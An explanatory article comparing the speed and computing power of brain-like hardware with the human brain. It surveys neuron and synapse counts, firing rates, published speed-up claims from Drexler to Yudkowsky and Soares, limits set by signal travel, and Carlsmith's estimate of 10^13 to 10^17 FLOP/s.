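# How fast brain-like hardware could run, and how much computing power it takes to emulate a human brain

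## The brain's parts and the units in which computation is counted

Since the 1980s, writers on future technology such as the engineer Eric Drexler have claimed that hardware built like a brain could run about a million times faster than the brain, or fit far more computation into the same volume. Much of the case for these claims depends on how much the brain computes, and published estimates range from about 10¹² operations per second to many orders of magnitude more.

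### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its branching extensions, called dendrites, receive most of the incoming signals, and one long fibre, called the axon, carries signals away from the cell body. The axon splits near its end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, usually on one of that cell's dendrites. A thin gap separates the two cells there.

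Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter drifts across the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, which moves that cell's voltage slightly towards or away from its own threshold. Modellers represent the size of this change with one number, the synaptic weight.

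A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and most estimates of the brain's computing power count these events. The brain also signals in other ways. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 survey for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith lists chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue, direct electrical junctions between cells, the electric fields around active neurons, and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

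The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, place about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum (which fills only a tenth of the brain's volume) and fewer than 1 billion everywhere else. The total comes from a 2009 count of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four counts, which range from 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that they support a mean anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and got 62 to 72 billion, which supports a mean between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* used a different counting method on the cerebrum of four Danish subjects, and its results were compatible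 with the 2009 count, though at the low end of the normal range. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the whole span from 61 to 99 billion is less than a factor of two and other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten.

Synapses, one of those inputs, are 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only with an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found are of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. The best count is for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion synapses there, give or take 17%, or roughly 10,000 per cortical neuron. This puts the brain's total above 10¹⁴, the low end of the usual range, even without the cerebellum.

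Firing rates are even harder to estimate. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in patients, frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second (hertz, or Hz) at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 Hz or more during a task. These recordings may overstate the mean because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. The brain's energy supply also limits the mean rate. Carlsmith cites Lennie's 2003 estimate, based on the energy used per spike, that the cortex can sustain a mean of 0.16 Hz, or 0.94 Hz under assumptions that all understate the energy per spike. A sustained mean of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith gives these metabolic limits the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz.

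Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that one fast-firing type of neuron in slices of human cortex could sustain a firing rate of 338 Hz and momentarily reach 453 Hz. These rates are hundreds of times higher than the likely average for the brain, so a comparison with electronics depends heavily on whether it uses the peak or the average rate.

Spikes also take time to travel. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) estimated their speed in 74 epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The researchers sent a brief pulse into one spot, timed the response at another and calculated the speed from the delay and the length of the fibres between them. In adults, signals travelled at 3 to 6 metres per second on long tracts between distant regions and 2 to 3 metres per second on short ones between neighbouring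 folds. The delay includes the time synapses take to generate the response, so the axons themselves are probably somewhat faster.

Signal speeds in the brain vary widely around the average. *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 17 patients, reports mostly slow connections and a few fast ones within each of four major fibre bundles. Differences in axon thickness account for much of this variation. Many axons have an insulating sheath, myelin, and in these the speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* gives diameters from 0.1 micrometres in the cortex to more than 15 in the human spinal cord. Thin axons without myelin are at the slow end, and *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice, cites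 a speed of about 0.2 metres per second for them. The human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so a signal moving at 3 to 6 metres per second takes 28 to 56 milliseconds to go from one end to the other.

The human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres and weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, a power of 15 to 25 watts and an operating temperature of 37.3 °C. The usual round figure for power is 20 watts, or about 15 watts per litre.

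### Four units that do not convert

Older comparisons between brains and computers often use instructions per second. An instruction is one command to a processor, such as to fetch a number, compare two numbers, or jump to another part of the program. Some instructions do more work than others, and the available instructions vary between processors, so two machines can run the same number of instructions per second but do different amounts of work.

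Most recent estimates use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. It is more narrowly defined than an instruction, but its precision can vary. Standard operations use 32-bit numbers, half-precision operations use 16-bit numbers, and some chips use even fewer bits. If the precision isn't given, the same FLOP/s figure can therefore describe quite different amounts of circuitry at work.

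FLOP/s also leaves out memory and communication, which can limit an emulation more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single 2025 graphics processor, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, could supply. But the same model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip has 288 gigabytes.

Synaptic updates per second is a unit specific to brain simulators. It counts how many times the machine updates a synapse each second, which depends heavily on the program. A time-stepped simulation updates every element at each small step of simulated time, while an event-driven one updates only the elements that a spike reaches. If a synapse receives one spike per second in a simulation running in real time, a time-stepped program with one-millisecond steps updates it 1,000 times each second, while an event-driven program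 updates it once.

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is the number of links a computer follows each second in tests where it searches a large network of points and links. Following a link often means fetching data from a distant part of the machine, so TEPS measures how fast a computer moves data more than how fast it does arithmetic. Carlsmith reports that the research group AI Impacts compared a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 600 floating-point operations per link. That ratio reflects how engineers balanced data movement and arithmetic in those machines, and it may be very different in a brain or a chip built like one.

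These units cannot be converted exactly into one another because researchers do not agree on what a synapse does. A modeller who thinks that a spike merely adds a weight to the receiving cell's voltage will count one floating-point operation per synaptic event. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, counts at least 40 to model how the synapse's response unfolds over 20 milliseconds.

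### Speed, throughput and efficiency

Hardware can be powerful in its speed, throughput or efficiency, which can vary independently. Speed here means how quickly a chain of steps finishes when each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total number of operations per second, including those done in parallel. To compare hardware, it makes sense to divide throughput by volume. Efficiency is the number of operations per joule.

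Adding a second brain doubles throughput, but no chain of thought finishes sooner, and throughput per litre and operations per joule stay the same. If every part of one brain instead worked a thousand times faster, with the same size and the same energy per operation, each chain of thought would take a thousandth of the time and throughput would rise a thousandfold. Operations per joule would still be unchanged, so power would also rise a thousandfold, from 20 watts to 20 kilowatts in the same 1.35 litres.

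The distinction also determines which claims require an estimate of the brain's total computation. A reasonable trial value is 10¹⁵ operations per second, since Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Dividing by the brain's volume of 1,350 cubic centimetres gives about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per second per cubic centimetre, and dividing by its power use of 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. If the true total is a hundred times larger, both results are too, but the time a signal takes to cross the brain is unchanged. A neuron's speed can therefore be compared with a transistor's without knowing the total, but claims about computation per litre or per joule depend on it. So do forecasts of how fast a given computer could run a model of a whole brain. That speed is usually given as a speed-up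 factor, which is the number of seconds of brain activity simulated per second of real time. A model with a factor of 1 runs in real time, and one with a factor below 1 runs slower than the brain.

For efficiency there is a physical floor of a kind. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At the brain's 37.3 °C, or 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. (A 2016 paper by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith quotes, uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for body temperature, less than half of what the formula gives.) The limit is proportional to temperature, so it is lower for colder hardware. It applies only to erasing bits, so it is not a minimum energy per FLOP. An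 operation whose inputs can be recovered from its output erases no information and has no such minimum, while an ordinary floating-point operation may erase many bits.

### Copying the brain or matching what it does

Estimates of the brain's computing power address at least two different questions: how much is needed to simulate a brain, and how much is needed to emulate one. Zanichelli and colleagues, who follow a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about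 a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

This definition leaves open the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions, including wiring, cell types, plasticity and time resolution. The scale runs from random connections and a single type of neuron to a complete, verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds or less. They also set a minimum standard for counting a model as an emulation, which is separate from how accurate the model is, and reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. An emulation estimate is the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's internal processes at one of these levels of detail, so each level has its own estimate.

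Carlsmith instead makes a task-matching estimate of how much computing power would be enough to perform the tasks a brain can perform, by any method. His examples include writing code to solve a complex problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He considers only inputs and outputs, so the estimate doesn't cover consciousness or personal identity. He also assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so one cannot conclude from his figures that any particular computer would suffice.

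Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but fewer might do. The brain may likewise perform some tasks inefficiently, in which case a program could match it with far less computation. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the minimum computation for those tasks would be closer to what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether this is true.

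An emulation detailed enough to behave like the brain also performs the brain's tasks, so the computation it needs is an upper bound on the minimum needed for those tasks. Finding a program that performs the tasks with little computation does not show how much an emulation would need. Researchers don't yet know how much detail is enough for an emulation, even of a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, and the models that Zanichelli and colleagues described in 2025 reproduce specific behaviours.

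## Why electronic neurons are said to be a million times faster

### Drexler's two ratios

Drexler set out the argument in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines assembled molecule by molecule. He compares a synapse, which responds to a signal in about a millisecond, with experimental electronic switches of the time, which responded in about 12 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The switches were about 80 million times faster, which Drexler rounds to a hundred million. He also notes that nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and that electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A spike has to travel along an axon before it can act at a synapse, so the smaller improvement limits the overall speedup. Drexler concludes that an electronic device organised like a brain would run about a million times faster than the brain.

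Using the smaller ratio won't overstate the speedup, as long as both ratios are right. Suppose a signal takes one millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of fast axon and another millisecond at the synapse. In Drexler's device, the crossing takes a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and the switching takes 12 picoseconds. The total time falls from two milliseconds to about one nanosecond, a factor of nearly two million.

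He gets from one million times faster to ten million by making the device smaller. He calculates that, with thin wires and small switches, the brain's circuitry would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. The brain has more than a thousand times that volume and is roughly eleven times as long in each direction, so signals in the device would travel less than a tenth as far.

Drexler's travel ratio is, if anything, too low, because only the fastest axons come near the 100 metres per second he assumed. At the 3 to 6 metres per second measured on long tracts, the ratio is 17 to 33 times higher.

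The switching ratio is less reliable because, as Drexler himself pointed out, a synapse is more complex than a switch: it changes its structure as the brain learns. He proposed putting a tiny mechanical computer beside each switch to modify it, much as molecular machinery modifies a synapse. To run a million times faster, an electronic synapse must do in one nanosecond whatever a real one does in a millisecond. A bare switch needs only about an eightieth of that nanosecond, which leaves some time for the extra work. But a nanosecond is only two cycles on a processor with a 2 GHz clock (two billion cycles per second).

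### Later versions of the claim

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given similar ratios without deriving them. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, he described the brain's electrochemical method as ten million times slower than electronics. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the ratio at "several million times". Both ratios compare components, and he added that the brain makes up for slow parts by running a hundred trillion connections at once. His practical predictions were much more modest. In the talk, he expected a machine to get through a 20-year education in a few weeks or days, which is hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person, whereas a machine ten million times faster would take about a minute.

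Bostrom instead compared the firing rate of neurons, which peaks at about 200 Hz, with the 2 GHz speed of a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million. The comparison is in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Using the momentary peak of 453 Hz in slices of human cortex would lower the ratio to 4.4 million, while using an average rate of 1 Hz or less would raise it to two billion or more. Bostrom uses the comparison to explain that the brain works in parallel because whatever it does in under a second can take little more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. He does not conclude that a digital mind would think ten million times faster.

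Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with unusually fast neurons that fire a hundred times per second. To allow for a neuron being more than a switch, they suppose that one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, and conclude that a machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

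Yudkowsky and Soares explain the calculation further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website. The thousand operations happen one after another, and each can involve hundreds of transistors at once. They imagine a pulse whose strength changes along its route through 999 interactions, each of which affects the next. The allowance covers only the information that a spike passes on, not the work of determining whether the neuron fires. They acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that work, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in sequence. Another thousand would halve their result to 5,000.

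They estimate how fast hardware could do the abstract work of human-style thinking, so their estimate is closer to task-matching than to emulation. They do not claim that a thousand operations would simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations, gets back to a million by allowing more cycles per neuron. In the chapter *Scales*, he says that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 picoseconds, some 13 billion times faster. If an algorithm could work out a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough, because quite complex parallel programs fit into 10,000 cycles.

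But Hanson's cycle is much shorter than a processor's, because a signal in a processor passes through many switches in a row within one clock cycle. A cycle at 2 GHz lasts 500 picoseconds, more than 300 times as long as his. At that clock speed, his 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds and the speed-up factor drops to 4,000.

### How many clock cycles a neuron takes

One formula covers all of these calculations:

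speed-up factor = f / (r × k)

Here f is the clock frequency in cycles per second, r is the number of successive steps the machine takes to cover one second of brain activity, and k is the number of clock cycles per step. Bostrom's comparison has r = 200 and k = 1.

The firing rate is a poor guide to r. A neuron that fires once a second can still respond to inputs within milliseconds, and an emulation may have to reproduce the timing of spikes as well as their number. Programs that simulate spiking neurons therefore advance in steps much shorter than the gap between spikes, often 0.1 milliseconds. At that step length, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. If each step takes 1,000 clock cycles at 2 GHz, or half a microsecond, all 10,000 take 5 milliseconds, which is a speed-up factor of 200. Drexler's rule of taking the smaller ratio still applies, but that ratio is now 200, so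 the speed of the wires hardly matters.

An event-driven program does not necessarily need fewer steps than a time-stepped one. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so if the neurons that send it signals fire once a second on average, it receives 10,000 synaptic events per second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds. A processor that handles these events one at a time takes as many steps as the time-stepped program. It has an advantage only if each step requires less computation or the neurons fire less often.

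A thousand cycles is also easy to use up. A processor core that handles 100 neurons and spends ten cycles on each has used them all, before any delay in fetching data from memory. Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a real example from language models. Nvidia's A100 graphics processor has a clock speed of 1.41 GHz, but fetching data and setting up each operation take so long that any matrix multiplication needs at least about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy takes around 100 microseconds. A typical language model performed about 200 of these large multiplications in sequence to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which took 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles. The model therefore produced 50 tokens per second, which is not far from human reading speed.

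That figure describes one generation of graphics processors and one way of using them. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, the same chain would take less than a millisecond, though most of the chip would sit idle. Much of the delay arises because the whole model shares the chip's multipliers, which work through it a part at a time as the numbers arrive from memory.

Engineers could instead give every neuron and synapse its own circuit, as the brain does. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by hard-wired circuitry. In their simplest example, a machine records which neurons are firing, and fixed wiring determines which will fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they concede that it could not learn and would probably be too crude to do a brain's work.

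A less crude circuit would still need surprisingly few steps in sequence. Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that every calculation has a critical path, its longest chain of dependent steps, which extra processors cannot shorten. For many calculations, this path is far shorter than the total amount of work. One adder needs 9,999 additions, one after another, to sum 10,000 numbers. With enough adders, all the pairs of numbers can be added at once, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes 14 rounds.

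A neuron with 10,000 synapses could therefore sum its inputs in 14 cycles if each addition takes one cycle. If the synaptic weights, the decay of the voltage and the check against the threshold take six more, each step takes 20 cycles instead of 1,000. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a 2 GHz clock, this raises the speed-up factor from 200 to 10,000.

An engineer who replied to Erdil made a similar proposal for language models, with one multiplier for each connection. A model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. Each layer would then finish in one clock cycle, and the engineer estimated that the model would run one to two million times faster than a brain that steps at one to two kilohertz. Later in the same exchange, the estimate rose to ten cycles per layer. Running a million times faster would then require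 a 10 GHz clock, while the H100's 1.755 GHz clock would make the model about 175,000 times faster.

| Case | Clock | Steps per second of brain activity | Cycles per step | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's component comparison | 2 GHz | 200 | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 1 GHz | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hanson in *Scales*, fastest switches | 670 GHz | 50 | 10,000 | 1,300,000 |
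| The same count on an ordinary processor | 2 GHz | 50 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Shared processors, 0.1 ms steps | 2 GHz | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Dedicated circuits, 0.1 ms steps | 2 GHz | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Dedicated circuits, 1 ms steps | 2 GHz | 1,000 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Dedicated circuits, one step per 10 ms | 2 GHz | 100 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

At ordinary clock speeds, a millionfold speedup requires every neuron to have its own circuits. It also requires that a second of thought can be simulated in about a hundred steps from neuron to neuron, which is roughly Bostrom's limit on what the brain can do in sequence. If the exact timing of spikes matters, the same circuits have to take many more steps, and the speedup falls to a factor of 100,000 or 10,000. Researchers don't know how coarse the steps can be, so facts about hardware alone cannot settle the dispute. The machine must also have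 room for at least one dedicated circuit for each of more than 10¹⁴ synapses.

### Signal travel and the size of the machine

Even circuits that computed instantly would have to wait for signals from one another. For any connection, the speed-up factor cannot exceed the delay in the brain divided by the delay in the machine. Hanson assumes that signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. At that speed, a signal crosses a machine 15 centimetres wide in one nanosecond and a machine 100 metres wide in 0.67 microseconds.

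A signal takes 28 to 56 milliseconds to cross the brain at the speeds measured on long tracts, and 1.7 milliseconds at 100 metres per second, the speed of the fastest axons. Signal travel therefore limits the 15-centimetre machine to running 28 to 56 million times faster than the brain at the measured speeds, or 1.7 million times faster than a brain with only the fastest axons. For the 100-metre machine, the limits are 42,000 to 84,000 times and 2,500 times, respectively. *Scales* has a similar calculation for a brain-sized machine, with a range from one million to 300 million because Hanson includes axons as slow as 0.5 metres per second.

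These limits assume that the machine keeps the brain's layout, so that only distant neurons have long wires between them. If two neurons with a one-millisecond delay between them are at opposite ends of the 100-metre machine, the limit for that connection is 1,500. If a program exchanges spikes across the whole machine after every 0.1-millisecond step, the limit is 150, compared with 100,000 for the 15-centimetre machine. Adding the half microsecond of computing from the earlier example lowers the 100-metre machine's factor to about 86, and real supercomputer networks would lower it further because their delays are much longer than the signal's travel time.

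*Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell's long essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, compares how far signals travel per cycle in brains and computers. Cannell says the brain's fastest neurons fire about a thousand times per second, and the fastest axon signals travel 10 centimetres in the millisecond between two such spikes. Electronic signals also travel about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 1 GHz computer. An electronic device the size of a brain could therefore compute and send signals a million times faster than the brain while keeping the same balance between the two, but a larger device could not. Cannell suspects that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. He estimates that a brain-like machine running at gigahertz speeds would need about ten megawatts of power.

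The engineer's plan for dedicated circuits had the same problem. Another participant in the exchange calculated that 10¹⁵ multipliers on a single chip would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole chip could run no faster than about 300 kHz, only 300 times the 1 kHz that the engineer had given for the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. The work would be spread over some 10,000 chips, each with its own clock, joined by optical links, and every circuit would start on its next input as soon as it finished the last. This keeps throughput high, but a signal crossing the whole system still takes as long as before. Placing circuits that depend on one another close together can reduce the delay between them.

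Bostrom calculated how large a system could be if a signal had to travel from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. With axons that carry signals at 120 metres per second, it could be a ball 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. With optical links, its volume could be about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, roughly that of a dwarf planet. That is a ball about 1,050 kilometres across if light in the fibre travels at 70% of its speed in a vacuum, the typical figure Sandberg gives. Such a machine would respond no faster than a brain, however. To cut the round trip by a factor of a million, to 10 nanoseconds, it would have to shrink to about a metre across.

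### What a faster emulation would wait for

The faster an emulation runs, the longer the same delay seems to it. Sandberg made this point about delays within very large computers in an essay on "Jupiter brains", machines on the scale of planets, but it also applies to messages between machines. A signal in optical fibre takes about 27 milliseconds to get from London to New York by the shortest route. To an emulation running a million times faster than a person, that would seem like more than seven hours, and the reply would take another seven.

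A fast mind would also be limited by its senses and limbs. A camera that takes pictures a million times as often collects a millionth of the light in each, and Sandberg notes that random variation in the arriving photons eventually obscures the picture. Larger motors and arms take longer to respond, so a fast mind would find a human-sized body almost impossible to move. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes shrinking the body in proportion to the speedup, to about a millimetre tall for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. A body that small could not operate most laboratory equipment.

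Experiments are the most important case, because writers often invoke fast minds to predict fast scientific progress. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that progress would soon run into slower processes, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that can only partly run in parallel, gives a rough idea of the effect. If a fraction p of a project's time goes on thinking and thinking speeds up by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

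1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 90% of a project is thinking and 10% is waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the project finishes 10 times faster. If thinking becomes only 200 times faster, the project finishes 9.6 times faster, so the disagreement about clock cycles makes almost no difference here. If 99% of the project is thinking, the overall speedups are 100 times and 67 times. The full factor of a million matters only for work that involves almost no waiting for outside results, such as mathematics or software design.

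This calculation is weak because p could change. Researchers who could think for a subjective century between two experiments would presumably choose their experiments better, replace some with calculation, run many at once, and prefer small apparatus that responds quickly. How much this would help depends on the field. A bacterial culture that needs twelve hours to grow would still need twelve hours, which would feel like 100 days to an emulation running 200 times faster than a person and nearly 1,400 years to one running a million times faster.

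## Counting synaptic events to estimate the brain's operations per second

To get from synaptic events to the brain's total computation, an estimator multiplies the number of events per second by the operations that each one takes. A complete estimate has two more terms, one for working out when each neuron fires and one for learning:

total = (S × r × c) + (N × d) + L

S is the number of synapses, r is the mean firing rate in spikes per second, and c is the number of operations per synaptic event. A synapse has an event whenever the neuron that feeds it fires, so S × r is the number of synaptic events per second. N is the number of neurons, d is the number of operations per second needed to determine when one neuron fires, and L covers the changes by which the brain learns. Many published estimates use only the first term, S × r × c.

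### A range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith builds his main estimate this way. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A model that reproduced those signals for every cell would therefore perform the brain's tasks, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside the cells.

For the first term he takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a mean rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event:

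low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One operation per synaptic event is enough if a spike just adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial neural network usually needs two, because it multiplies each input by a weight before adding it. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply. The addition can also be done at low precision. Carlsmith cites estimates of about 5 bits or fewer for the strength of a synapse and 6 or 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, so he guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough.

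The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for what this simple model omits. When a spike arrives, the probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Christiano thought simulating this would take little computation, since a program only has to draw random numbers from a simple distribution. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter was less sure, and told Carlsmith that the brain might control this randomness in more complex ways. The effect of a spike also builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar's minimum of 40 FLOP covers this.

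Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or ten thousand to one, but a time-stepped model typically checks each neuron a thousand times a second, while the average synapse has an event once a second or less. These differences roughly cancel, so the second term is about as large as the first. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons (he rounds up from 86 billion). Applying a simple threshold every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A compact model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The top of the range is enough to run a standard model of the neuron's ion channels. The true requirement may be lower, because a program might not have to check every neuron at every step. Christiano suggested that it could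 collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate the resulting spikes together.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, and Carlsmith calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Several models of how synapses change fall within the same range, and many of the changes are slow, so a program could update them less often. He adds nothing for glia, diffusing chemicals and the brain's other signals. They may matter to what the brain does, but each is slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant than spikes at synapses. If all three terms were at their maximum of 10¹⁷, the total would be only three times higher, a smaller difference than rounding the inputs introduces.

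Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of his range in powers of ten, is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He explains his choice of 10¹⁵ in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), where he finds the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a program might not have to model each one. Evolution worked with limited energy and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so better designs may exist. This way of counting also gives figures that are too high for ordinary computers. Counting each transistor switch in a processor as one operation would give a total far above its FLOP/s, because a single floating-point operation takes thousands of switches.

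These reasons apply to a task-matching estimate. They give no grounds for expecting an emulation to need less than the count suggests, because an emulation has to include the redundant neurons and cannot replace the brain's methods with better ones. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the way he found the more than 30 experts he consulted may have favoured people who expected low figures.

### Why earlier counts came out higher

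Kurzweil and Bostrom used the same formula in the late 1990s and got totals 20 and 100 times larger than 10¹⁵, respectively. The difference comes from their inputs, which Carlsmith quotes.

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all, and 200 calculations per second at every connection. His number of connections and his single calculation per event are at the low end of Carlsmith's ranges, but his rate is 200 to 2,000 times Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 Hz. At Carlsmith's rate, his estimate would be 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

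Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumed 5,000 synapses on each of 10¹¹ neurons, signals arriving at 100 Hz, and 5 bits per signal, with each bit counted as an operation:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom gave this as 10¹⁷. Again, only the rate is outside Carlsmith's ranges, and lowering it to 0.1–1 Hz gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Bostrom's unrounded total is about 12 times Kurzweil's, even though his rate is half as high, because he assumes five times as many synapses and five operations per event.

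Treating bits as operations can also lower the total. Robert Freitas estimated in 1996 that 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second, handle 10¹⁴ bits per second. Supercomputers of the time worked with 64-bit numbers, so he divided by 64 and got about 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom counted five operations per synaptic event and Freitas counted 1/64 of an operation, a 320-fold difference that comes entirely from how they converted events to operations.

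Other estimates differ mainly in how much computation they allow for each synaptic event. Sarpeshkar's 2010 figure of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s assumes 240 trillion synapses and a rate of 5 Hz, or about 50 FLOP per event for the synapse's response, learning and firing combined. In 2005, Kurzweil raised his estimate to 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind. He kept roughly the same number of events per second but allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites.

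### Mean and peak firing rates

Recordings and the brain's energy supply are both strong evidence against a mean firing rate of 100 or 200 Hz. Neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of those in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Lennie calculates that the cortex has only enough energy to sustain a mean rate below 1 Hz. The same calculation implies that a mean of 13 Hz would use more energy than the entire body does.

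AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence to reach a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. A mean rate of 10 Hz would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it would also mean that Lennie's estimate is 10 to 100 times too low.

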